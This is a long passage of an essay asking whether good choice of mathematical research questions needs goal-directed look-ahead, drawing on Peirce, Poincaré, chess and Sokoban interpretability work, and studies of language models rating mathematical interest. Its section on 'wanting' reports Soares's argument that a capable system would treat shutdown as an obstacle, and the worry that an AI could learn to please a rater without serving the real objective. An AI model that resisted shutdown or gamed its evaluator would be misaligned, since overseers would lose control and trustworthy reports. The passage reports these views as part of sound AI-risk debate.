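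Prediction alone cannot determine what a result is worth, though, because somebody has to decide what counts. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao argued at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that mathematicians should ask about their field's goals and values as well as how good AI will become. Peirce's theory doesn't settle this either. At the end of his note, which Mapping Ignorance quotes, he remarks that the theory assumes the aim is truth, and that when the aim is personal distinction "the economics of the problem are entirely different". With a different aim, the same forecasts would lead to different choices.

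### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023 Nate Soares, writing about AI risk, observed that AI systems were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and also did not seem to want much. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

He used "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour, in which a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. An ordinary blender does not want to blend apples, but if one spat out its oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

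Soares argues that long tasks bring surprises, and that a system that takes up a new target at every surprise will not reach its original one. A system that reliably finishes long tasks must therefore keep turning back towards its target, which is what he calls wanting. He considers this almost tautological. He also thinks wanting is a matter of degree, so a chess program that wins whatever its opponent does already has a little of it. He adds that the target need not be the one the system's makers trained it to pursue, and that a system good at getting past obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

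This fits the way Wiles kept working towards modularity after his first proof failed, but it fits the choice of a question less well. Soares contrasts his persistent planner with one that wanders off after every new attraction, yet choosing questions well often means leaving one for a more promising one. The mathematician who drops C after a failed probe rightly abandons her target at the first obstacle. To count her as wanting something in Soares's sense, we have to say that her target is the greatest expected worth, and that she keeps turning back towards it, whichever question offers it.

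One reader of Soares's argument compared many human wants to a pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they are not, without trying to stay open. A mathematician's interest in a particular question may come and go in the same way. If she is to choose well throughout her career, something has to stay constant as these interests change. It could be a habit of forecasting what will matter or a liking for a certain sort of mathematics. Soares's definition covers both, since it concerns only behaviour.

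Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that reorienting around obstacles is not the kind of wanting that people disagree about. If someone asks a language model how to achieve X or Y, it will suggest methods that take the obstacles to that goal into account, so whoever writes the prompt controls what the system wants, in Soares's sense. Arguments about AI risk depend on a system having wants that people can neither control nor test. Christiano thought that most of the argument's force came from switching between these two meanings of wanting.

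Soares argued against a related proposal, that people could safely rely on a system that only gives advice. The world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance, just as nobody can choose all their moves at the start of a chess game. The adviser would therefore have to respond to each new result, and so would end up steering events.

Others replied that people could ask an AI again at each step, and that it would only need to aim to answer the current question well. If a person rated an AI's work each hour by how well it seemed to serve a six-month objective, the AI might learn to satisfy the rater without ever wanting the objective. A defender of Soares agreed that a system that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but insisted that it would still want things. He thought it was a separate question whether its wants would stay visible and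 controllable after much more training on results.

For the choice of questions, Christiano's reply seems to me largely right. It splits the first premise into two parts, predicting outcomes and preferring some over others. Suppose someone asks a model which of A, B and C would do the most for number theory, and then which would earn a company the most press coverage. A model that answers both well can forecast what the results would lead to, but the person asking has supplied the criterion both times. Choosing well may therefore require only the predicting part of outcome-directed cognition. Christiano's reply depends on someone supplying the preference, so it applies less as people leave more of the research agenda to the system.

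### Does mathematics steer the world anywhere?

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who both write about AI risk, argued over a similar point. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to imagine an AI trained to prove theorems, perhaps with one program setting problems for another to solve. Ngo expected that it could become far better at this than any person without having goals about the world. He thought mathematics relied much more on pattern recognition than running a company does, because a chief executive needs motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods. He also took the language model GPT-3 as evidence that a system could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

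Yudkowsky replied that Ngo underestimated how much different abilities have in common. People prove theorems with the same abilities they use to chip handaxes and deal with one another, so a system that acquired those abilities through mathematics might well apply them elsewhere. An AI that drives only red cars would be very close to being able to drive a blue one, even though it never needs to. He also said that human mathematics is "very much about goals", because people want to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.

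He conceded that a system might prove something as hard as the abc conjecture, a famous problem about sums of whole numbers, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. It could use a vast store of fairly shallow patterns and a very deep search, but he thought some outer program would still have to direct that search.

The mathematical results of 2026 do not show whether Yudkowsky or Ngo was right. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture could have come from wide memory and extensive searching, which Yudkowsky had allowed for. It also came from a general-purpose model, not the purely mathematical system Ngo had in mind.

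The part of the exchange about science bears more directly on problem choice. Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous to automate than theorem proving, partly because scientists have to devise experiments. That involves planning, judging the value of information, and searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish between hypotheses. The probe of C is this kind of experiment, because the mathematician chooses it only for what she would learn from its results. So if Yudkowsky's division between science and theorem proving is a good one, choosing mathematical questions belongs with science, even when answering them does not.

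Ngo's side of the argument raises the objection that solving an intellectual problem is different from achieving an outcome in the world, and this applies to Soares as well. A proof is the same whoever reads it, and searching for one doesn't steer the world toward any particular outcome. One critic of Soares gave the example of a chess program that can plan superbly but does nothing when its opponent tips over the board, because nothing in the program represents the physical board.

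Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever its makers call the task. That is true and matters for safety, but it does not answer the objection, because an output can have effects without the system choosing it for those effects.

The objection is strong when the system is given a problem and weaker when it chooses one. If a result's worth lies in what other mathematicians do with it, a system that chose questions by predicting their worth would be predicting people's behaviour and preferring some behaviour over other behaviour. It would have a reason to care whether anyone read its papers, and there are ways to get papers read that have nothing to do with good mathematics. A designer could avoid this by defining worth inside mathematics, for example as the number of later theorems whose proofs use the result. The system would then be trying to influence only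 which proofs exist. But it is doubtful that such a count would favour the questions mathematicians care about, especially if Tao is right that heavy optimisation will make goals that used to advance together diverge.

### From outcomes to a chooser who represents them

Even if the best choice of question depends on outcomes, whoever makes it need not represent those outcomes. With Peirce's pendulum, for example, the best way to divide the observing time depends on the errors each division would produce. But an observer with written instructions to spend three quarters of the time with the heavy end down will choose correctly while knowing nothing about errors.

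In that case Peirce had done the forecasting for him. But even there forecasting was not strictly necessary, because the Survey could have tried many divisions of the time and kept the one whose results agreed best. Reliably good choices show only that something in the chooser's history must have responded to outcomes, which might have been the chooser, a teacher, or a training process that rewarded good results.

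A defender of the first premise can point to the variety of situations a researcher meets. Peirce pointed out that twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one thing from 2²⁰, which is more than a million. Likewise, a project with twenty probes, each of which can succeed or fail, has 2²⁰ possible histories, and the best next step may be different in each. Nobody could write instructions for all of these histories, and no training record could contain them all. Soares gives a similar reason for thinking that a reasoner is a way of compressing a plan too large to write down.

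So a good chooser must rely on something more general than a list of past choices, but an estimate of a question's value is general enough and doesn't require predicting what a result would lead to. Prediction has an advantage over such an estimate only when new questions differ from old ones in ways that affect their worth, and only if the predictions are reasonably accurate, which they may not be for questions whose rewards arrive forty years later.

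Peirce did not think that calculation alone was enough. He believed that people have a natural instinct for truth, and that without it they would have had to guess at random and science would never have progressed. He said that finding the right hypothesis on fundamental points had seldom taken more than two or three good guesses. He also warned that nothing had wasted so much time and money in research as inquirers' attachment to what seemed likely to them.

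## Could trained taste choose well without looking ahead?

Mathematicians who describe how they choose what to work on often describe a feeling. In two of the best-known accounts, Henri Poincaré (in 1908) and Jacques Hadamard (in his 1945 book on mathematical invention) thought that mathematicians choose mostly by a sense of beauty, much as Peirce thought that people have an instinct for truth. Such a feeling could replace a forecast if it had been trained on how earlier choices turned out. Training of this kind works very well, at least in chess.

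### A sense of beauty

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, a chapter of *Science and Method*, Poincaré observes that anyone can combine known mathematical ideas in new ways. Most of the combinations would be worthless, so inventing consists in choosing among them. The good ones connect facts that people had wrongly thought unrelated. Mathematicians do not inspect the combinations one by one, since a lifetime would be too short. Poincaré guesses that the unconscious forms great numbers of them blindly and that only those that stir our feeling for elegance become conscious. Stepping onto an omnibus in Coutances, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define a new class of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once and checked the idea only when he got home.

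Poincaré argues that pleasing ideas tend to be useful because the mind can take in an elegant arrangement as a whole, and seeing a well-ordered whole makes us foresee a mathematical law. He admits that this sense of elegance can mislead. When one of his sudden ideas turned out to be false, it would almost always have been elegant if true.

Poincaré described ideas that occur to someone already at work. Hadamard extends his account to the choice of problem. He writes that we usually know nothing in advance about how fruitful a result will be, but that the sense of beauty can inform us, and he "cannot see anything else allowing us to foresee". He valued the ability to choose a problem so much that he provisionally classed students who asked him for a research topic as second rate.

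Hadamard's evidence is a list of choices that turned out well. The Greeks studied the ellipse with no use in mind, and two thousand years later Kepler needed it to describe the orbits of the planets. In 1893 Hadamard worked on a question about determinants only because he felt it deserved interest, and his answer became essential to a theory that Ivar Fredholm published in 1900. Élie Cartan studied a class of transformations in 1913 for their beauty, and about 15 years later physicists needed his ideas to make sense of electrons.

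Looking ahead could hardly have guided any of these choices, because nobody could have predicted what they led to. But Hadamard's list leaves out the beautiful questions that led nowhere, so it cannot show how often beauty is a good guide. He does admit that he underestimated the beauty of one question in geometry and gave it too little attention, and that he failed to discover Fredholm's theory although he had supplied a necessary part of it. In a passage reproduced in MacTutor's *Jacques Hadamard's failures*, he blames most such failures on directing attention too narrowly.

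Whether a machine could acquire this sense depends partly on where people get it. According to the computer scientist Seymour Papert's essay *The Mathematical Unconscious* (The Daily Papert, 1978), Poincaré believed it was innate. He also thought no machine could do the mathematician's sifting, because the rules are so delicate that people feel them but can hardly state them. This is a good argument against a machine that follows stated rules, but a machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state them.

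### How to store foresight

Suppose an archive describes 400 questions that mathematicians took up decades ago, and historians score each one for what came of it. Of the 200 questions that linked two distant fields, 30 scored 10 points and the rest scored 0. Of the 200 that improved a known numerical bound, 160 scored 1 point and the rest scored 0. A model that learns to predict the score from the type of question with the smallest average squared error will learn the average for each type, 1.5 for links and 0.8 for bounds. Given a new question of each type, it will choose the link without simulating anyone's work on either question.

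Look-ahead would have produced the same 1.5 by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results: 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 0. The probabilities came from frequencies in the archive, and the values came from the historians' scores. Training did this calculation in advance, and a real model would store foresight in the same way, though it would use thousands of features instead of two types.

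The stored number no longer separates the probability from the worth. If mathematicians came to value links half as much, the 1.5 should fall to 0.75, below the figure for bounds, but the model would keep choosing links until someone rescored the archive and retrained it.

The archive also includes only questions that somebody decided to pursue. If people pursued only the links that looked unusually promising, then 1.5 is too high for an ordinary link, and we couldn't tell this from the archive.

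### Chess without search

A chess engine can score the moves that nobody played, so chess offers a cleaner test of whether trained taste can choose well without looking ahead. In mathematics, researchers have had to compare language models' judgements with people's.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million online chess games and used Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters. To play, the program scores each legal move and makes the one with the highest score, without searching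 through the opponent's possible replies.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast chess against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, solved 95.6% with the help of search. The network was weaker against other programs, with a rating of 2299 to Stockfish's 2713, so training had given it much of the benefit of Stockfish's search but not all of it. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

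Ruoss and colleagues also compared smaller chess networks. One learned to predict how good each position was and solved 77.5% of puzzles. Another, trained on about as many examples, learned only to copy the move Stockfish ranked best and solved 65.7%. The researchers think the difference may come largely from the second network having seen only the best moves. A model that learns from published mathematics is in a similar position, because the literature mostly records which questions people chose and contains little about how valuable the others would have been.

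The large network also had trouble finishing games. It was trained on Stockfish's scores, which counted every forced win as 100% and so did not distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five. It also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could drift from one winning plan to another and risk a draw or even a loss. The team had to add a rule for consulting Stockfish when the top five moves all scored above 99%. A mathematician who chose afresh every morning by taste alone might likewise move from one good question to another and finish none. But the network's trouble came partly from the scoring, and training on scores that favored quicker wins might have fixed it without any search.

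Stored judgement can also recognise things that calculation tends to miss. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the team behind Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, describes a network that finds the only drawing move in a position. The network correctly evaluates the resulting position as a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break. Engines that search often misjudge fortresses because the stronger side still has more pieces however many moves ahead they look.

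### Whose values?

In the chess experiment, the values came from Stockfish, which scored the moves, and from its programmers, who had decided that winning was the aim. If the labels had favored losing, the same training would have produced a network that picked losing moves.

In *Implicit consequentialism*, Christiano describes an ideal case of this arrangement, a machine that always acts as its user would have instructed. The machine is a consequentialist whenever its user is one, but building it adds no new goals, because all its consequentialism "flows through the user’s head". A model trained on the judgements of number theorists might similarly choose questions as if it cared about the future of number theory, even though only the number theorists did.

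A comment under the note would keep the phrase for processes like natural selection, which forecast nothing but still favour whatever helps cause what they select for. This makes the number theorists' position harder to defend. If they scored a model's questions by how many people later worked on them, training would favour fruitful questions but also ones that merely sounded exciting, whether or not anyone wanted this.

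Christiano adds that such a system "may be optimizing internally", and that training has also optimised it. Users may also want an AI to exceed their own abilities, and then they can no longer check each choice against what they would have done. The possibility of internal optimisation matters most here, because if training on other people's foresight produced a network that looked ahead for itself, its choices would no longer come from taste alone.

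### Look-ahead that nobody built in

Researchers have tested this by examining the numbers inside game-playing networks. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with search, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network receives one position and gives a probability for each legal move. Its training data came from an earlier model's searches, so it too had learned from the results of looking ahead.

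They collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network that looked ahead would need to use information about h4 to choose the knight move.

The network keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each square of the board. The researchers replaced one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position and measured how far the probability of the right move fell. In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, replacing them on the square where the player's following move, after the right one, would land reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square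 of the immediate move, gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

They also found a component that often carries information from the later square back to the earlier one. Deleting one number there, out of about 1.5 million like it, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a small model to predict from the network's activations where the player's next move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when given activations from an untrained copy of the network.

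This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions, but the researchers chose those positions for their difficulty and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network considers several lines. How far it looks ahead varies a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override this look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

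DeepMind's network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so Jenner and colleagues think it may also have learned to look ahead. Ruoss and colleagues tested smaller networks that had the same total size but different numbers of layers. The 2-layer network solved 54.7% of puzzles, and the 16-layer network solved 81.3%. More layers leave more room for step-by-step calculation, though they could also help in other ways.

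Both chess networks learned from engines that search, which may have made look-ahead easier to learn. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had no such teacher and learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can easily get a box stuck for good. The network had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it did.

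For each square of the board, the researchers could read from the network's activations whether the player would step there again, whether it would push a box away from there, and in which direction. Together, these predictions usually traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route would not work. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start of a level, these plans improved.

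The researchers then changed the plans directly. In 200 levels with a short route and a long route for the player, the network normally took the short one. They altered its activations to encode the long route, and when they did this in the final layer, the player took that route 98.8% of the time. In 200 similar levels with two routes for a box, the change worked 80.6% of the time. Random changes of about the same size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from watching examples.

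So a program with no visible search may still be planning. Training rewards good choices, and in Sokoban look-ahead evidently helped the network make them well enough that training produced it. The network's preference for solved levels came from the people who designed its reward, but the network now uses that preference to choose between its own plans. By the usual definition, this is outcome-directed cognition, though only within a puzzle game.

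This makes the rival explanation harder to state for mathematics, because "it has only learned taste" describes how a system was trained, not whether it looks ahead when it chooses. These studies do not show that choosing a mathematical question requires look-ahead, though. Chess and Sokoban have exact rules, so a network can work out what follows from a move. The consequences of a question depend on what other mathematicians do over many years, so a network might gain much less from predicting them. Such predictions would also be harder to detect. Jenner and colleagues knew the right continuation of every puzzle and could look for it inside the network, whereas nobody knows the right continuation of an open question.

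### Theorems that compress other theorems

A model trained on past judgements also learns the mistakes in them. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, propose a measure of interestingness that needs no human ratings. In their account, a collection of known theorems is a good summary of everything provable from given axioms if the collection is short and many provable statements lie within a few steps of it. A new theorem is useful to the extent that adding it improves the summary.

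The first n odd numbers add up to n². Without this theorem, checking that the first 1,000 odd numbers add up to 1,000,000 takes 999 additions. If k, the number of steps allowed, is 5, only sums of up to six odd numbers are within reach. With the theorem, every such sum takes two steps, substituting n and squaring it, so a few symbols bring infinitely many statements within reach. Once the theorem is known, an ugly variant, such as the same statement with 7 added to both sides, adds no value because it is no shorter and brings nothing new within reach. The value of a theorem therefore depends on what people already know.

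The compression criterion is forward-looking, but it depends only on what follows logically from a theorem. A system that counted how often later proofs used its results could raise the count by persuading people to use them, but persuasion would not improve its score on the compression criterion. A system using the compression criterion would still be outcome-directed if it worked out how much each candidate would bring within reach and then pursued the best one.

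Nobody can apply the criterion exactly, because the calculation is far too expensive. Bengio and Whitammer suggest that it may be enough to look at how, and how often, people use a theorem. That requires no forecast, but it is no help with a conjecture that nobody has used yet. They also suggest preferring statements whose truth is uncertain. If a learner gives a statement probability p of being true, its uncertainty in bits is

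H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is one half and about 0.08 when p is 0.99. A learner can calculate this at once, with no look-ahead. But uncertainty is a poor guide by itself. Whether some extremely distant decimal digit of π is even is about as uncertain as a statement can be, and the answer would bring almost nothing else within reach.

They also suggest training a generator to produce conjectures in proportion to their estimated interest, so that it finds many interesting ones rather than a single best one. Once trained, the generator would not need to forecast anything to produce a conjecture. As with the chess networks, the forecasting would have been done during training, wherever the estimate of interest came from.

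Human preferences also return because someone has to decide which statements count for more. Most provable statements interest no one, and without that weighting a theorem could score well by shortening their proofs. Work on the idea has continued, for example in *Compression is all you need* (2026), which uses compression to model mathematics.

### When a new idea changes what matters

The main objection to learned taste is that it can be expected to fail where choosing well matters most. In the sixteenth century, Girolamo Cardano began calculating with the square roots of negative numbers, which mathematicians of his day considered absurd. Hadamard says one would describe this as "pure madness", but that algebra and analysis could not have developed as they did without it. A model trained on the mathematics Cardano knew would probably have scored the idea as a mistake.

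Defenders of learned taste can reply that it extends to unfamiliar cases. Nearly every new chess game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, and DeepMind's network plays them well. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a similar network on positions unlike those in its training and concluded that it can combine what it has learned in new ways. The Sokoban network could still form plans in levels with extra boxes, or with walls that appeared and disappeared. But in all these cases, the aim and what made a position good stayed the same.

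Trained taste works well when a discovery gives an old question new features. When Ribet proved in 1986 that the modularity conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem was no longer an isolated curiosity. A mathematician whose taste favored questions connected to the center of the field would have been drawn to it at once, with no retraining, because she could now see the connection.

At other times the features of questions stay the same but their value changes. This could happen to difficulty if machines answered in hours questions that used to take people decades. A mathematician whose taste had been trained to favour hard questions would then choose badly until she learned from new cases. Someone who looked ahead could notice the problem sooner, provided she understood why hard questions had been fruitful.

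The best reply to the objection is that look-ahead often fails in the same places. To forecast what imaginary numbers would lead to, Cardano would have needed a model of mathematics in which they were fruitful, and the past gave him no more reason to form that model than to like the idea. Look-ahead has an advantage only when the chooser's understanding of consequences holds up better in new circumstances than her sense of what is good. It does in chess, because the rules stay fixed. The rules of logic also stay fixed in mathematics, but they are a poor guide to what people will invent.

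The compression criterion might have done better than either, because it favors whatever shortens proofs, however strange it looks. Hadamard quotes a remark that the shortest way between two truths about real numbers often passes through the imaginary ones. The equation x³ = 15x + 4 shows what this means. It has the solution x = 4, but the general formula for such equations gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121),

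which looks meaningless. If you calculate with √−1 as though it were a number, you find that (2 + √−1)³ = 2 + √−121. The first cube root is then 2 + √−1, the second is 2 − √−1, and they add up to 4. But the criterion could have favored imaginary numbers only once somebody had tried calculating with them and seen that proofs became shorter.

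## How well do language models judge which results matter?

Language models can predict fairly well which mathematical results people will single out, even in papers posted after the models' release. At least part of mathematical taste therefore seems learnable from past mathematics. The evidence that models can predict which results will prove useful is weaker. No test so far shows that models care whether a result is singled out or proves useful.

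A high score on such a test could mean several things. For example, Szemerédi needed the regularity lemma for one proof, and mathematicians later found many other applications. A model might predict that mathematicians would praise the lemma by rating it highly, naming it or listing it among important results. It might predict that later proofs would use the lemma. Or it might prefer a future in which people praise or use the lemma, and act to bring that future about. Anyone who infers goals from good problem choice assumes that the model has this preference and acts on it, which an accurate prediction doesn't establish.

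A model could also score well from memory, without judging anything. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about famous theorems, so one that recognises Fermat's little theorem can rate it highly.

### Contest problems

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve language models with two groups of people. The first group was 63 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each of them rated ten problems for interest and for difficulty, from 0 to 100, after thinking about each for at least a minute. Of the 18 problems used in all, eight were based on American school contests, eight were hand-written variants of those, and two were controls. One control was "What is 28 + 13?", and the researchers dropped anyone who rated its interest above 90.

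Each model rated every problem 20 times, and the researchers compared its average for each problem with the people's average. The squared correlation, R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. Two random halves of the people agreed with each other at an R² of about 0.72. So the best models, from Mistral, matched people's average ratings about as well as one group of people matched another. But the study used only 18 problems, and including a simple sum that almost everyone should find dull probably raised all of these figures.

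A model can match people's average rating of a problem without matching the spread of their ratings. Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model rates it 50 four times. Both averages are 50, but to turn the model's ratings into the people's you would have to move them by 30, 10, 10 and 30 points, or 20 on average. Mishra and colleagues measured this quantity, the Wasserstein distance, for every problem. The ratings from two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart on average. Ratings from Mistral's 7B model were 12.4 points from the people's, compared with 21.2 for GPT-5 and 21.9 for OpenAI's o3. Pooling the ratings of o3 and three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1, so a mixture of models can match the distribution of people's ratings better than one model can.

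The second group was 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They graded eleven qualities, such as a simple statement, a surprising result or ideas useful elsewhere, by how much each generally adds to a problem's interest. For every quality, their answers ran from "not important" to "very important". Most of the models gave only one or two different grades per quality when asked 50 times. The competitors also rated past Olympiad problems, but most problems received only one or two ratings, too few to compare with the models' ratings problem by problem.

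When the models rated how interesting problems were, they may partly have been rating difficulty. The R² between a person's interest and difficulty ratings averaged 0.47, but it was above 0.8 for most models and 0.96 for o3. Some of this gap may be noise, since each person rated only ten problems, once each. If the rest is real, these models would make the same mistake as a mathematician who favours hard questions, and would choose badly once machines made those questions easy.

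An AI that set its own questions would also have to judge questions that no person had written. Mishra and colleagues had three of the models write contest problems, discarded the invalid ones and asked 30 new participants to rate 24 of the rest. People found many of them interesting, with average ratings of about 60 for each model. But the models poorly predicted which ones people would like. The best correlation was 0.34 (R² = 0.11), which could easily be due to chance.

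The study therefore covers only how much school contest problems appeal to people who like mathematics. It doesn't cover usefulness, because mathematicians don't build theories on contest problems, and few if any participants were research mathematicians.

### The theorems that mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used choices that mathematicians had already made instead of asking for ratings. The main source was Mathlib, Lean's main library, which has 237,115 theorems of the relevant kind. Many files begin with a list of their main results, and in those files Gangloff labels each listed theorem 1 and every other theorem or lemma 0. A second label records whether a theorem appears on one of four curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems. A third records whether its description gives it a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". Gangloff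 calls this prominence discourse centrality, to distinguish it from how often other proofs use a theorem.

A program then measures 15 features of each theorem that are available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results that the proof rests on, and how many subfields it draws on. Each feature is a ranking within the theorem's own subfield, so an unusually long proof in algebra counts the same as an unusually long one in analysis. A theorem's score is the weighted sum

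I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(x),

where φₖ(x) is the value of feature k for theorem x. Gangloff fits the weights so that the score separates the theorems that people singled out from the others.

Gangloff tests how often the score ranks a main result above another theorem in the same subfield. For example, a subfield with five theorems, two of them main results, has 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a main result and another theorem. If the score ranks the main results first and fourth, the one in first place is above all three other theorems and the one in fourth place is above only one, so the score gets 4 of the 6 pairs right, or 0.67. Statisticians call this fraction the AUROC. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1.

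Gangloff compared the score with ratings from a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, which was not trained on the labels. Given each theorem's statement without its name, the model rated the theorem from 0 ("a routine technical lemma") to 9 ("a famous landmark theorem"). The AUROCs for each label were as follows.

| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
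| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

When Gangloff also showed the model the proofs, it did about as well as the features, except on the curated lists, where it did better. Gangloff thinks it did better there because the model has learned which results people teach and survey, and no measurement of a theorem can contain that information.

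Adding later use to the 15 features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Use alone is also a poor guide to which theorems in Mathlib mathematicians single out. A model that learned to predict how much a theorem is used might therefore not predict whether mathematicians single it out, or vice versa.

### What subfields share and authors don't

Gangloff also asked how far one set of weights would serve for all three labels. With shared weights, the AUROC for main results fell from 0.783 to 0.758. Since 0.5 is chance, the shared weights kept

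(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.91

of the signal. They kept 99% for the curated lists and 98% for the named theorems. The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields.

Weights fitted to a single subfield did slightly worse than weights fitted to all subfields together. Separate weights also gave no improvement across about 30 categories of research papers. Algebraists and probabilists may still value different things in ways that the 15 features miss. Separate weights are also noisier because they are fitted to fewer examples.

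Gangloff studied which results 500 prolific authors stated in the introductions to their papers. For each author, Gangloff estimated how the author's weights differed from the common weights, separately on two halves of the author's papers. The two estimates had a correlation of between 0.15 and 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors. So authors have stable tastes of their own, but accounting for them improved the AUROC on new papers by only 0.008.

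### From finished theorems to open questions

All of this concerns theorems that already have proofs, whereas someone choosing a question has only a statement. In Mathlib, features of the statement alone gave an AUROC of 0.674 for main results, compared with 0.756 for features of the proof alone. The gap was larger in ordinary research papers. Gangloff tried to predict which results were stated in the introductions of 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018. Features of the statement reached 0.529, barely above chance, and the language model reached 0.669. Gangloff's score would therefore be more useful for deciding which finished proof to publish than which question to take up.

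The model also has trouble with small differences between questions, which matter to anyone who has to state a conjecture precisely. Gangloff used a language model to write special cases, weaker versions and generalisations of 1,467 theorems, and kept the variants that a computer could prove. When Qwen2.5-32B rated each original and its variants, it put the original first in 45% of cases, compared with 26% for random choice. Some variants may be as interesting as the originals, so even a perfect judge might not reach 100%.

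Definitions are harder still to judge. The features reached only 0.609 in predicting which definitions the library lists as main ones, and the language model reached 0.549. How much later work used a definition was a better guide, at 0.677. But once Gangloff accounted for how much Mathlib used each definition in July 2024, the features did not improve predictions of which definitions it would use most later. Daniel Litt listed making an interesting new definition among the signs of high-quality research, and the square roots of negative numbers were one such idea. If the form of a definition is such a weak guide to its importance, neither learned taste nor a forecast will help much in judging it.

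Gangloff's closest test of usefulness is predicting which results later papers cite individually, as in "Theorem 3.2" of an earlier paper. In 4,244 papers, the features and the language model together predicted these citations with an AUROC of 0.601. Using only whether a result appeared in its paper's introduction and whether it was called a theorem or a lemma gave a higher AUROC, 0.625. Both methods did better than chance, but only weakly, and a citation doesn't necessarily mean that anyone used the result.

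### Papers and their citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two whole papers has more citations. From 2.1 million papers posted up to 2024, they paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date, keeping a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count. Only 32,182 of the resulting 720,341 pairs, about 4.5%, were in mathematics, while 83% were in physics.

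The models saw titles, abstracts and dates. They wrote out their reasoning and picked a paper, and training rewarded correct picks. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 new pairs with larger differences in citations. They showed each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that always picked the first paper would score zero, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%.

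Training raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7% overall and from 79.9% to 89.7% in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84.8% in mathematics without this training. When the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-30B only on computer science papers, its accuracy in mathematics still rose to 83.3%, so some of what it learned is not specific to mathematics. It may have learned, for example, that papers with broad methods attract more citations than papers on special cases.

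A model could also do well by guessing which papers were by well-known authors or on popular topics. To check this, the researchers tested pairs linked to the same professor and, separately, pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. But the professors came from a ranking of computer science departments, so the authorship test is weak evidence about mathematics.

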